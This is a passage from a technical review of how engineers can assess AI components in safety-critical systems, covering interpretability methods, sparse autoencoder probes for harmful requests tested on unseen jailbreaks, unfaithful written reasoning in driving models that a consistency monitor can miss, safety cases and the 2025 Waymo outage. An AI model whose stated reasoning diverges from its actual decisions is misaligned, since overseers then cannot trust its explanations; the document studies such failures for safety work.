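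The thesis applies the method to classifiers of film reviews and tweets, with inputs of 25 to 100 words. Each word could change to anything within a region around it in the network's numerical representation of words, such as a region containing its 25 nearest neighbours. The method also repaired explanations from a tool called Anchors by adding missing words. Anchors looks for a sufficient set of words but does not prove that the set is sufficient.

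Allowing larger changes made the explanations longer, and some searches reached the two-hour time limit. Images have far more pixel values than these texts have words. For German traffic signs, Falconmore combined attribution scores from several sampled versions of a Bayesian network. The combined scores indicate how consistently a pixel matters but do not prove that the highlighted pixels are sufficient.

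The proof is also limited in fog, as robustness certificates are, because fog changes all the pixels, including the ones held fixed in the explanation.

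## Understanding a model's internal mechanisms

Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover the computation a network performs from its parameters and its activations, which are the values its internal units take for a given input. Knowing this computation would support a stronger claim than an attribution map can. If engineers knew what a sign detector computes, they could work out its answer for a snow-covered sign without testing it on one. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) says that full understanding may allow such predictions, but that detecting failures of generalisation remains a significant challenge for current methods.

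Suppose engineers find one part of the detector that responds to red areas and another that responds to octagons, and the detector outputs "stop" when both respond strongly. They could then calculate how much snow it takes to hide the octagon. The calculation is right only if the parts really respond to red and to octagons, if no other part, such as one that responds to the letters, affects the output, and if the detector works the same way in snow.

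### Small networks with a known algorithm

The best-known success is a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers a and b and outputs the remainder after division by 113. Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, recovered its algorithm from the weights. The network converts both numbers into sines and cosines at a few frequencies k and combines them using trigonometric identities. Each possible answer c then gets a score that behaves like

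Σ_k cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113).

The right answer gets 1 at every frequency. An answer that is wrong by one gets 0.998 at k = 1 but only 0.44 at k = 20, so a few frequencies together distinguish the right answer from the others.

Such a network first memorises its training examples and later suddenly begins to answer unseen ones correctly. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) reports that the components of the general algorithm formed before this jump in test performance. Measuring them therefore gave evidence of the improvement before ordinary tests did.

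This modular addition task has only 12,769 possible inputs, so a developer could test them all. Even for a task this small, *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) reports that the memorising part of the network remains unexplained. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that different training settings produced different mechanisms for the same task, and that later work refuted a claim that one algorithm covers a whole family of related tasks. An engineer who retrains a component may therefore have to repeat the analysis.

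Researchers can also use an explanation of how a model works to prove a minimum accuracy. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) did this for one-layer transformers that find the largest of several numbers. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a program that uses the explanation to calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy over a stated distribution of inputs. Better explanations gave shorter proofs and tighter bounds. The main obstacle was that the proof has to assume the worst about each small unexplained error, and these errors add up. Like a robustness certificate, a guarantee of accuracy in snow would need a mathematical description of snowy images.

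### Four tools

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's activations h. For example, it might estimate the probability that an image contains an octagon as σ(w·h + b), where σ converts the sum into a probability. A probe trained on clear images would pass a test under distribution shift if it still recognised octagons in snow or identified the snowy signs that the detector misreads. But a probe shows only that the activations contain the information, not that the detector uses it.

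Causal interventions test whether a model uses a particular part of its internal activations. In activation patching, the engineer replaces some activations with those from another input. For example, the engineer might take the activations of the part that responds to red when the detector sees a blue sign, and copy them into the computation for a stop sign. If the detector no longer outputs "stop", it was using that part. Ablation removes the part's contribution. The finding would successfully predict the detector's behaviour in snow if the same intervention had the same effect there, or if the detector failed on exactly those snowy signs where the part no longer responds.

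Single units often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder therefore rewrites the activations as a sum of learned directions, called features:

h ≈ b + Σ_i f_i d_i.

Here d_i is the direction of feature i and f_i is its strength, which is zero for almost all features on any one input. One autoencoder for the language model Gemma 2 has about 131,000 features, of which 114 are active on average. An "octagon" feature would pass the test if, in snow, it still meant "octagon" and a rule using a few such features worked better than one using the raw activations.

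Circuit tracing tracks how features affect one another. *Circuit Tracing* replaces parts of an 18-layer language model with approximations that are easier to interpret, then draws a graph of the steps leading to one output. The software package *circuit-tracer* includes error nodes for what the approximations miss, and lets users change a feature to check whether the output changes as the graph implies. To predict outputs under distribution shift, a graph drawn from ordinary inputs would have to give the right output for unusual ones without large contributions from the error nodes.

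### How much of the computation a circuit covers

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts that performs some task. Researchers measure its faithfulness by disabling everything else. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) uses the formula

F = (circuit − disabled) / (full − disabled),

where each term is the margin by which the right answer outscores a wrong one: with only the circuit working, with every part disabled, and with the full model. If the margins are 3.4, 0 and 4, the circuit's faithfulness is 85 percent.

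A circuit's score depends on how the researcher disables the rest of the model. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* gives the example of a part that always outputs the same non-zero value. Setting that value to zero can ruin the circuit's score, while replacing it with the part's output on another input changes nothing.

A faithful circuit can still be incomplete. For example, an obstacle detector may report an obstacle if either its camera or its radar detects one. In clear weather, a circuit with only the camera path reproduces every detection, so it scores 100 percent for faithfulness. In fog that blinds the camera, the circuit misses obstacles that the full model still detects by radar. The usual test for completeness is to remove the same part from the circuit and the full model and compare the results. Without the camera path, the circuit detects nothing but the full model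 still works, which shows that the circuit lacks the radar path.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) combines two kinds of intervention to find such paths. For example, if a detection system needs both of its sensors, disabling one stops detection. If it needs only one of them, disabling either one alone has no effect, but starting with both disabled and restoring one brings detection back.

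Recent circuits can be small and accurate without describing the model well. *Certified Circuits* (2026) presents a method for finding circuits that do not depend on the particular data used to find them. For ResNet-101, an image classifier, its circuits used 34 percent of the network and reached 95 percent accuracy on ImageNet, while circuits from an existing method used 70 percent and reached 83 percent accuracy. The full network's accuracy was only 78 percent. If these figures cover the same images, the 95-percent circuits and the network disagree on at least 17 percent of them. Because the circuits are more accurate than the model, they are a poor guide to when it fails.

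Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* that a small part of a language model's network, mostly in the early layers, can reproduce the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Reproducing the probabilities of less likely tokens takes more of the network. This complicates safety work, where an unlikely output may be the one that matters.

A circuit may also fit only the inputs on which researchers found it. *Same Task, Different Circuits* reports that models that accept both images and text use different circuits for the same task depending on the form of the input. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests circuits found with one wording of a task on other wordings. It finds that the faithfulness of an unchanged circuit varies by a median of 5.6 percentage points between samples of 200 prompts, so a smaller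 drop on a new wording could be chance.

### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so an autoencoder can't be checked against them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore built artificial data with known features, and their autoencoders recovered only 9 percent of those features. Autoencoders may do better or worse on real activations.

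Another way to judge the features is to use them for a practical task. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained classifiers on 113 data sets, using either a language model's raw activations or its autoencoder features. For each task, they selected the method that did best on validation data. They selected autoencoder features for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance was slightly lower than when those features were not an option.

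They also tested eight tasks under distribution shift, for example by changing the language or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Plain logistic regression on the raw activations often generalised better. Performance improved on two tasks when they kept only the feature whose description best matched the task, which suggests that some of the other features reflected accidental patterns in the training data.

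At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues ran a similar test in 2025. They trained probes to recognise harmful requests to a language model, then tested them on new data sets and new jailbreaks, which are phrasings designed to get around the model's safeguards. A linear probe on raw activations reached an AUROC of 0.999 on the new data, although the researchers had expected rules based on a few autoencoder features to generalise best. Fitting the training data took about 20 features, since a single one was not enough, and those 20 did well on ordinary test data but distinctly worse on the new data.

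They also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations to see what the reconstruction loses. Compared with a probe trained on the original activations, its performance was lower by 0.0018 on ordinary test data and by 0.048 on shifted data, a drop about 27 times as large. The reconstruction therefore looked almost complete on familiar inputs but was much less complete on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data reduced the drop on shifted data only to 0.039.

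The comparison is somewhat unfair to the autoencoders, because the researchers had used them to clean the data. One feature responded to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless examples contained questions. Without the cleaning, the linear probe might have learned to use question marks to identify harmless examples. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could also expose such faults in data. Smith and colleagues came to doubt that even an ideal autoencoder should outperform the probe, since "harmful" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. They nevertheless gave research on improving autoencoders a lower priority.

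### When a description stops matching the model

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether an explanation that fits familiar data also fits new data. They trained two-layer transformers to close nested brackets of 20 types. They then simplified one attention head, a component that assigns a weight to each earlier position in the input, and used the resulting network as a stand-in for the original.

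When the attention head's internal vectors were reduced to as few as four dimensions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified network often gave different answers. Another simplification, which made the head attend to a single position, matched the original except on brackets nested more deeply than in training, where it performed slightly better. An engineer who relied on this second simplification would have overestimated how well the original head handled deeper nesting.

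They repeated the test with networks that predict the next character of computer code. For words that had appeared earlier in the program, simplifying one attention head left 75 percent of the original model's correct predictions unchanged in Java, the training language, and as few as 61 percent in other languages. The gap was smaller for spaces and keywords, and it did not appear for Java code with deeper nesting.

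Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, obtained a more positive result. They trained 270 small transformers to judge whether strings of brackets were valid. The training data fitted two rules. The first requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the second also requires the brackets to be properly nested, so the string ")(" satisfies only the first. All the models were at least 99 percent accurate on ordinary data, so ordinary tests could not reveal which rule a model had learned.

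The researchers looked for attention heads that tracked violations of nesting in ordinary strings. Models with such a head were more likely to apply the nesting rule to the unfamiliar strings, as predicted. The researchers found a similar link in 79 models that turn English statements into questions.

But an attention head that predicted the rule did not always help the model apply it. For one type of head, disabling attention made the models better at applying the nesting rule. In 25 percent of cases, heads of this type also favoured different brackets on unfamiliar strings. Disabling attention lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6 percent on average but had large effects on unfamiliar ones, and the two effects were weakly correlated (0.24). So if an engineer disables part of a detector and sees no change on clear images, that part may still matter in snow.

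Some single-layer models applied another rule to unfamiliar strings, classifying a string as valid if its first bracket was an opening one. They cannot have relied on this rule for ordinary strings, because it misclassifies half of the invalid ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from an earlier stage of training and that the models had learned to suppress it only on familiar data. If so, even a correct account of how a model handles ordinary inputs could miss the mechanism it uses under unusual conditions.

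The method is also hard to apply to cars. Li and colleagues could check the link between heads and rules because they had hundreds of models and knew the right answers for the unfamiliar strings. To establish a similar link for snow, a developer would have to train many detectors and test them on the labelled snowy images that the prediction was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Checking the mechanism on each new input

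An engineer can also check whether the known mechanism is still working when an unusual input arrives. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. In one task, the model decides whether a price lies between two limits by comparing the price with each limit and combining the results.

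Their method, counterfactual simulation, takes the activations that represent such an intermediate result in the new question and copies them into questions the model is known to answer correctly. If the outputs for those questions change as the mechanism implies, the method predicts that the model's answer to the new question is right. The table compares the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones using this method, the best of several confidence scores, and a linear probe on the last token of the prompt.

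| Task and change | Model accuracy, before and after | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price between limits, new currency | 96 to 91 percent | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Identifying a person in a sentence, new language | 98 to 83 percent | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Recalling facts, new examples in the prompt | 90 to 78 percent | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiple-choice questions, distracting text | 65 to 55 percent | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
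| Following an instruction, reworded prompt | 97 to 92 percent | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation was best in eight of ten such tests. In the table, it leads by more than 0.2 on the first two tasks, whose mechanisms researchers know well, and by less than 0.1 on the others, whose mechanisms they know only in part. Nobody fully understands how a large object detector works, so it is more realistic to expect the smaller advantage there.

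The changes also left the logic of each task intact, whereas fog removes information from the image. Because the method needs the new input, it can monitor a model at runtime but cannot make a forecast before the input arrives. It requires no labels from the new condition, but it has to run the model several times for each input, which a car may not have time for.

Li and colleagues cite one case in which researchers predicted a failure by studying a model's internal mechanisms. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) inspected a language model's attention patterns on a counting task, proposed a specific way it would fail, and confirmed it by constructing a kind of visual illusion for the model. This shows that studying a mechanism can lead engineers to a failure that random tests might miss, but it does not show how often that failure would occur in use.

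### Robot policies

Most of this evidence concerns text. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) studies networks that take camera images and a written instruction as input and output movements. It notes that there has been relatively little interpretability work in robotics.

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026, *Not All Features Are Created Equal*) recorded the activations of π0.5, a model that controls robots, during one task and injected them while the robot faced a different scene. In 99.6 percent of 1,968 simulated episodes, the robot repeated the movements of the first task. On a physical arm, the injected activations overrode the written instruction in all 26 runs in one orientation and in 18 of 26 in another, while random activations never did.

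Grant and colleagues conclude that the policy's movements are closely tied to particular scenes, which would explain why small changes to a scene make such robots fail. Other researchers had already observed those failures in benchmarks, so this explanation came after the fact. The intervention's effect also differed between the two orientations, which shows that the effect of an intervention can depend on the conditions.

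Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, explain why interpretability tools for language models do not transfer easily to robot-control models. A robot's output is a movement instead of a readable word, and checking the effect of a changed activation means running the whole task again. They looked for features linked to key moments in the arm's movement. Changing those features had the strongest effects in OpenVLA, one of the models they tested, but the features' usability depended on the model and on where in the network they intervened.

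Researchers are only now studying some basic questions. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no earlier systematic study of how rewording an instruction affects what happens inside these models.

A search of arXiv preprints posted since June 2025 found no study that used a model's internal mechanisms to predict how often a component would fail in an unusual condition. The search covered the internals of robot policies, and reasoning and action in driving models, but not reactors, aircraft, or circuits inside driving and perception networks. The nearest safety-critical example is the aircraft landing study that proposes checking whether the features a vision model normally relies on are present in its internal representation.

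### Written reasoning in driving models

Some driving models generate a sentence of reasoning before they plan a path, such as "Turn right because the one-way sign directs traffic to the right." Reading this sentence is much easier than examining the network's internal mechanisms, but it is another output of the network and may have little to do with how the network chose the path. *Commit2Drive* (2026) summarises audits of driving models that found the reasoning often did not match the scene or had only a weak connection to the planned path.

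It is easy to check whether a driving model's written reason agrees with its path, but agreement does not show that one caused the other. If a car brakes and the written reason is a pedestrian, the network may have derived the two separately from the image. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) proposes two interventions that can help test whether the reasoning affects the path. One changes the meaning of the reasoning and measures whether the path changes. The other edits the image to remove the object mentioned in the reasoning, then has the model generate both outputs again. If the car still brakes without the pedestrian, the stated reason was at best incomplete.

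Driving models that predict paths more accurately do not necessarily give more faithful explanations. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) compares several ways to train a driving model. The methods that predicted human drivers' paths most accurately were also among the most likely to produce justifications that did not fit the model's own path. Rewarding accurate paths still raised overall faithfulness by about 15 percent compared with training by imitation alone. Another method, Pinocchio, which rewards reasoning that supports the action, achieved the highest faithfulness but lost about 5 percent in path accuracy.

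In these tests, another AI model, Gemini, judged whether the reasoning was consistent with the action. A model trained for consistency might therefore learn to write reasoning that fits its path without using that reasoning to choose the path. Only an intervention on the reasoning would show whether this had happened.

*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) instead compares the model's reasoning with its planned path while the car is driving. A mismatch, such as a stated plan to stop and a path that continues through the junction, is a good reason to trigger a fallback, whichever is wrong. But if fog hides a pedestrian from the camera, the model may write that the road is clear and plan to drive on. The reasoning and the path then agree, so the monitor raises no alarm.

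## Using the results in a safety argument

In many safety-critical industries, engineers have to justify decisions such as whether a detector may go into a car in a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety case as a documented, structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context of operation.

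A widely used format for safety cases separates claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is true or false, evidence is material such as a test report, and an argument is the reasoning that connects them. Engineers start with a broad claim, such as "the car is acceptably safe in this city", and split it into narrower ones until evidence can support each directly. The format comes from industries such as aerospace, rail and nuclear power, where engineers design to a precise specification and the safety case stays largely valid until the design changes. AI models lack such a specification, and a supplier may update a model outside the system owner's control, as Lee and colleagues point out.

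### One claim about rain

Suppose a safety case for an automated car includes the claim that the detector misses at most 1 percent of obstacles in rain. The engineers have to state the heaviest rain and the smallest obstacle the claim covers, and the distance at which the detector must find an obstacle.

| Premise | Evidence that can support it | Assumption that remains | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
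| The test drives represent the rain the car will meet | Weather records, and OOD detection on images from use | No important difference went unnoticed | Rain at night is far more common in use than in the tests |
| The detector misses few enough obstacles in those tests | A count of misses, or conformal risk control | The test obstacles are independent, or exchangeable with those in use | Most of the obstacles come from a few drives |
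| Small changes to the image do not cause misses | Robustness tests and certificates | The artificial changes resemble real ones | Real drops on the lens cause misses that simulated drops did not |
| The detector responds to obstacles, not to something that accompanies them | Explanations, followed by experiments on the suspected feature | The engineers suspected the right feature | The detector loses a car when someone edits out its reflection on the wet road |
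| Rain heavier than in the tests triggers a fallback | Uncertainty values, OOD detection or a rain sensor | The signal changes before the detector starts to fail | The detector misses a pedestrian while the signal looks normal |
| The car runs the network that the engineers tested | Version records, and repeated tests on the car's computer | The repeated tests would reveal any change that matters | An update replaces the network |

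The 1 percent figure comes only from the premise about misses in the tests. By the zero-failure bound, 299 independent obstacles without a miss support the claim at 95 percent confidence. If the detector misses two, the same confidence requires about 630 obstacles. Obstacles from the same drive are not fully independent, which is why Patel and Jung could conclude so little from their LiDAR tests once they counted whole recordings.

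Conformal risk control can also limit the share of missed obstacles, but this leads to more false detections and needless braking. An uncertainty value attached to each detection is much less useful for supporting a claim about missed obstacles, because a missed obstacle has no detection and therefore no uncertainty value.

Robustness tests on artificial rain and explanations of single outputs can check the assumptions that let engineers apply the count from the test drives to the car in use, but they don't give a miss rate for real rain. They are better at refuting those assumptions than at confirming them. For example, if the detector misses cars after someone edits out their reflections, the engineers know what to fix and which scenes to collect, whereas if it still finds the cars, they have ruled out only one of many possible shortcuts.

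An update can invalidate most of this evidence. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report by a British safety consultancy for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), warns that even the order of the training data can significantly change the resulting model. Any change to the training is therefore likely to require complete revalidation. A detector retrained on more images of rain may well be better, but the test on the 299 obstacles would probably have to be repeated, because it was run on the previous version.

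### Why the results cannot be multiplied

Multiplying the results of different methods does not give a meaningful probability. If a component's prediction sets have 95 percent coverage, its certified accuracy is 66 percent, and a circuit found inside it has a faithfulness of 85 percent, the product is 0.53. That number is not the probability of anything, because the first two figures are shares of different things and the third is a ratio of score margins.

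Failure probabilities are at least the same kind of quantity, but multiplying them requires independence. Suppose a detector and its monitor each fail once in 100 demands. If their failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 demands, or 10⁻⁴. Nuclear risk analysts often allow for dependence with a factor β, the share of each part's failures that have a common cause and disable both parts. If q is the failure probability of each part, then

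P(both fail) ≈ βq + [(1 − β)q]².

With q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, this is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 1.1 × 10⁻³, which is 11 times the figure for independent failures. Shared causes account for more than 90 percent of the total, so making all the other failures ten times rarer would reduce it only to about 1.0 × 10⁻³.

Dependence can arise without any common defect, simply because some conditions are hard for both parts. For example, suppose the detector and the monitor each fail on 0.2 percent of demands in light rain and 8.2 percent in heavy rain, and a tenth of the demands occur in heavy rain. Each still fails once in 100 demands overall. If their failures are independent within each kind of rain, the probability that both fail is

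0.9 × 0.002² + 0.1 × 0.082² = 0.00068,

nearly seven times the 10⁻⁴ that the overall rates suggest. A functional profile with separate rows for light and heavy rain would reveal this, provided someone thought to separate them.

An engineer needs to know how often the monitor fails when the detector fails. In the example with β = 0.1, this rate is about 11 percent, although the monitor fails on only 1 percent of all demands. Showing with 95 percent confidence that this rate is at most 1 percent takes 299 independent detector failures, all of which the monitor catches. If the detector fails once in 100 demands, collecting that many failures takes about 30,000 demands in rain.

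An engineer who doesn't know how the two parts' failures are related can guarantee only that both fail together no more often than the more reliable one fails, which here is once in 100 demands. Doubts about the premises of a claim are easier to combine, because the probability that at least one premise is false is at most the sum of the doubts, however the premises depend on each other. If an engineer has a 3 percent doubt about whether the test drives are representative, a 5 percent doubt about the count and a 2 percent doubt about the fallback, that probability is at most 10 percent.

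Valiaveedu's view of AI as a "dependent failure mode" fits these calculations, but it appears only in the abstract. The paper does not model the dependence or give a value for β.

Adelard discusses replacing one large vehicle with several small autonomous ones. This reduces the harm from a single crash, but it may help little if all of them run the same software and fail for the same reason. Developers can train each copy on a different subset of the data, but the effect on the models is unpredictable, and every version has to be tested separately. This also doesn't remove the more serious common causes of failure, such as wrong training data or a missing requirement. Vehicles with truly different software might avoid these, but Adelard expects their interactions in a shared area to be unpredictable, because none of them can fully model the others.

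### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and the power cut stranded Waymo's robotaxis. The cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm that its choice is the safest.

Waymo said its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the San Francisco outage, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), a Reuters report. But the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in requests for confirmation, and the delayed replies added to the congestion. Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), attributes the gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of disabled signals.

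Crossing dark signals is a reasonable test of each car, and 7,000 successes are a lot, but calculating a failure rate also requires the number of crossings that went wrong. The weak point was the fallback, which all the cars shared. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 cars each make one request an hour and each request takes one minute to answer. About 17 staff can handle this. If a power cut raises the rate to six requests per car, 100 staff are needed. A team of 40, more than twice the usual need, would fall behind by 3,600 requests every hour. Such a surge would almost never happen if the cars' requests were independent, but a power cut affects all the cars at once.

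Stopping was also unsafe in some places. *CA* (2026), a Mass Transit article based on the mayor's text messages, reports that at 5:46 p.m. he told Waymo's chief executive that one of the cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo paused its service at 6 p.m. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) observed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff might have had to free certain cars first, which is hard if the software and the remote staff treat each car separately.

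Waymo responded with a software update for the whole fleet. According to Smart Cities Dive, the update is meant to let the cars cross such junctions "more decisively", and the company also promised better emergency procedures. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) also says the update is meant to improve how the cars handle power cuts. If the cars request confirmation less often, staff are less likely to be overwhelmed, but the cars then make more decisions at dark signals without human confirmation.

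California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and Public Utilities Commission, which license robotaxis, said they were looking into the incident. The DMV was also discussing emergency response with the manufacturers and drafting rules on the safety, accountability and responsiveness of remote drivers. Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted regulators to require proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for backup remote operations in case of a catastrophic failure.

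Many Waymo cars again stopped at once on 4 July 2026, adding to gridlock during San Francisco's celebrations. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026) reports that the mayor then asked the state for standards on autonomous vehicles during major events and emergencies. In November 2026, the DMV ordered Waymo to stop driving on California's freeways. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that Waymo linked the stoppage to encounters with construction zones on one of them, Highway 101. When the cars in a fleet share software, a fault that appears on one road may also occur on similar roads.

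### Two attempts to combine the evidence

*Toward Maturity-Based Certification of Embodied AI* (Darling, Hesu and colleagues, 2026), from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, proposes a scoring system for AI in physical machines. It uses a table with a row for each quality a trustworthy system should have, such as robustness, and a column for each stage of development, from requirements to monitoring in use. Assessors would give each cell a maturity level from 1 to 5. The paper gives the following example for robustness.

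| Level | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|
| 1 | Informal tests of a few scenarios |
| 2 | Documented tests that cover the identified operating conditions |
| 3 | Systematic tests guided by measurements, with numerical limits on performance |
| 4 | Statistical guarantees, such as conformal prediction, checked across the operational domain, and monitoring in use |
| 5 | Mathematical proofs that combine into guarantees for the whole system, and formally verified safety mechanisms |

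Uncertainty quantification is their example of a measurement that could support such scores, because it gives numbers, can trigger a fallback, and sometimes comes with a guarantee. They are trying it on a system that detects drones in camera images. They use an ensemble of models to find the synthetic images with the highest uncertainty, then generate more images like these, retrain the models and measure the uncertainty again.

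Darling and colleagues report a preliminary finding that the model is less likely to be right when its uncertainty is high, but give no figures. They do not calculate a maturity score for the detector, and they list as an open question how to turn a finding such as "high uncertainty in forested terrain at dusk" into a score. They have also not decided how high the uncertainty must be for the system to raise an alarm. The study supports using uncertainty to find weak spots, but it does not test the scoring system.

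Measuring progress by uncertainty can also mislead, because retraining can make the members of an ensemble agree more without making them right more often. The developers therefore need to count errors on real images as well. The order of the levels is also questionable. A proof for the whole system would be excellent evidence, but a developer is more likely to have proofs about small pixel changes. For the claim about rain, a statistical test on real rain is stronger evidence than such proofs.

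Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, combine the evidence in a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which arrows show which ones influence which. Each variable has a table with its probability for every combination of the variables that point to it. If Pa(xᵢ) stands for those variables, the probability of a complete set of values is

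P(x₁, …, xₙ) = Πᵢ P(xᵢ | Pa(xᵢ)).

Their example is a car that parks itself and brakes when its object detector finds an obstacle. The developers start from a hazard, such as a collision with a hidden pedestrian, and trace its causes to measurable conditions like fog, lighting, rain and speed. They give each condition numerical ranges. For example, rain counts as heavy from 0.77 cm an hour, and the densest class of fog has a visibility below 60 metres. These conditions become variables in the network, together with how well the data cover the relevant scenarios, how uncertain the detector is according to Monte Carlo dropout, and how adequate the tests were. While the car drives, its sensors supply the current conditions and the network calculates a confidence score.

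Invented numbers show how such a score arises. Suppose that in rain the data are adequate with probability 0.6 and the dropout uncertainty is low with probability 0.8, independently of each other. Experts estimate that the detector works with probability 0.95 if both hold, 0.7 if only one does, and 0.3 if neither does. The score is then

0.48 × 0.95 + 0.44 × 0.7 + 0.08 × 0.3 = 0.79.

If the experts had chosen 0.5 instead of 0.7, it would be 0.70. No detector has changed in between, only an opinion about it.

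Experts set most of the network's probabilities at first, and developers can later refine them with simulations or operational data. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance ran the network in the driving simulator CARLA while a program changed the weather, and showed that a car can update the network's score as it drives. They do not compare the score with how often the detector fails, so nobody knows whether a score of 0.8 means the detector works 80 percent of the time, or even whether failures are more common when the score is low.

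Some of the inputs also need work. Data coverage is measured as the proportion of scenes in the data set that are relevant, so a larger set can score lower even when it contains more relevant scenes. A set with 100 rainy scenes out of 1,000 scores 0.1, while one with 10,000 out of a million scores 0.01. An algorithm that refined the ODD limits from simulated drives produced a rule that, as printed, allows dim vehicle lighting under a low sun but excludes brighter lighting. This may be an accident of the simulated data, and an engineer should check such rules before using them.

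A Bayesian network has one clear advantage over multiplying separate results, because it can represent a common cause. If arrows run from "heavy rain" to both the detector and the monitor, the calculation accounts for their tendency to fail together. Someone still has to draw those arrows and find the probabilities. When the paper converts a fault tree into a network, it multiplies the causes' individual probabilities to get the probability that they occur together. This again assumes independence wherever the diagram lacks a shared cause.

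### What standards and regulators ask for

For cars, ISO 21448 starts from scenarios, which it sorts by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. It requires developers to reduce the risk from hazardous scenarios, including unknown ones, to an acceptable level. Robustness tests and searches for failures suit this purpose well. ISO/PAS 8800 applies to the AI part of the vehicle and requires an assurance argument, supported by evidence on the data, the tests, the safety analysis and the measures taken during operation. It covers robustness and explainability, among other properties, but sets no general pass mark for either. Valiaveedu adds UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, which requires a safety case and indicators that show when the system in use departs from that case.

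The European Union Aviation Safety Agency covers all three families most directly. In its March 2024 concept paper, it asks developers to analyse a trained model's stability and robustness, give users suitable explanations, and indicate how reliable an output is, using an uncertainty estimate if necessary. The paper is guidance for applicants, and the agency proposed more formal specifications in November 2025. In its more general 2024 roadmap, the US Federal Aviation Administration favours introducing AI step by step, starting with lower-risk uses, and distinguishes models that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning. The roadmap sets no acceptance criteria for uncertainty estimates, robustness tests or explanations.

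Adelard is the most sceptical of the three families. Its report is advice to ONR and not a regulation, but it gives a detailed picture of what a nuclear safety case with AI might look like. The consultancy considers it very unlikely that anyone can build enough confidence in the component itself. It therefore wants engineers to analyse the whole system, including the operators, before they analyse the component. A safety case can then argue one or more of three things:

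- the system tolerates any failure of the component
- other parts of the system prevent the failure from causing harm
- the component removes greater risks than it adds, and the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable, which is the test in British safety law.

Adelard considers a component's confidence value an approximation at best, and warns against reading it as a probability or using it in reliability calculations. It also advises against relying heavily on out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors. Testing remains necessary, but Adelard doubts that it can demonstrate the reliability that safety systems usually need. Testers of ordinary software concentrate on limiting values and assume predictable behaviour in between, but a trained model can fail far from any obvious limit. The report also finds that current AI, apart from simple models such as decision trees, cannot provide a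 meaningful explanation of an output.

Adelard's warning conflicts with the Sandia proposal, in which uncertainty values trigger fallbacks and count towards certification. The warning is right about raw confidence values, but it is too broad if it includes thresholds that developers have tested. Conformal risk control and Learn then Test do not rely on the value being a probability, so an engineer could cite the error limits from these methods in a safety case for the conditions in which the developers collected the data. Adelard's warning still applies in full to new conditions.

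### Whether a monitor can replace knowledge of the component

If the AI component is so hard to characterise, engineers might do better to run a conventional system they understand in parallel, ready to take over when the risk rises. Valiaveedu calls this a "Guardian Angel". Examples are a reactor's protection system and its emergency diesel generators. Aviation researchers have developed a similar approach called run-time assurance, in which a monitor repeatedly checks whether the fallback could still keep the system safe if it took over now, and hands it control before that is no longer possible. Developers can then optimise the AI for performance and rely on the conventional part for safety.

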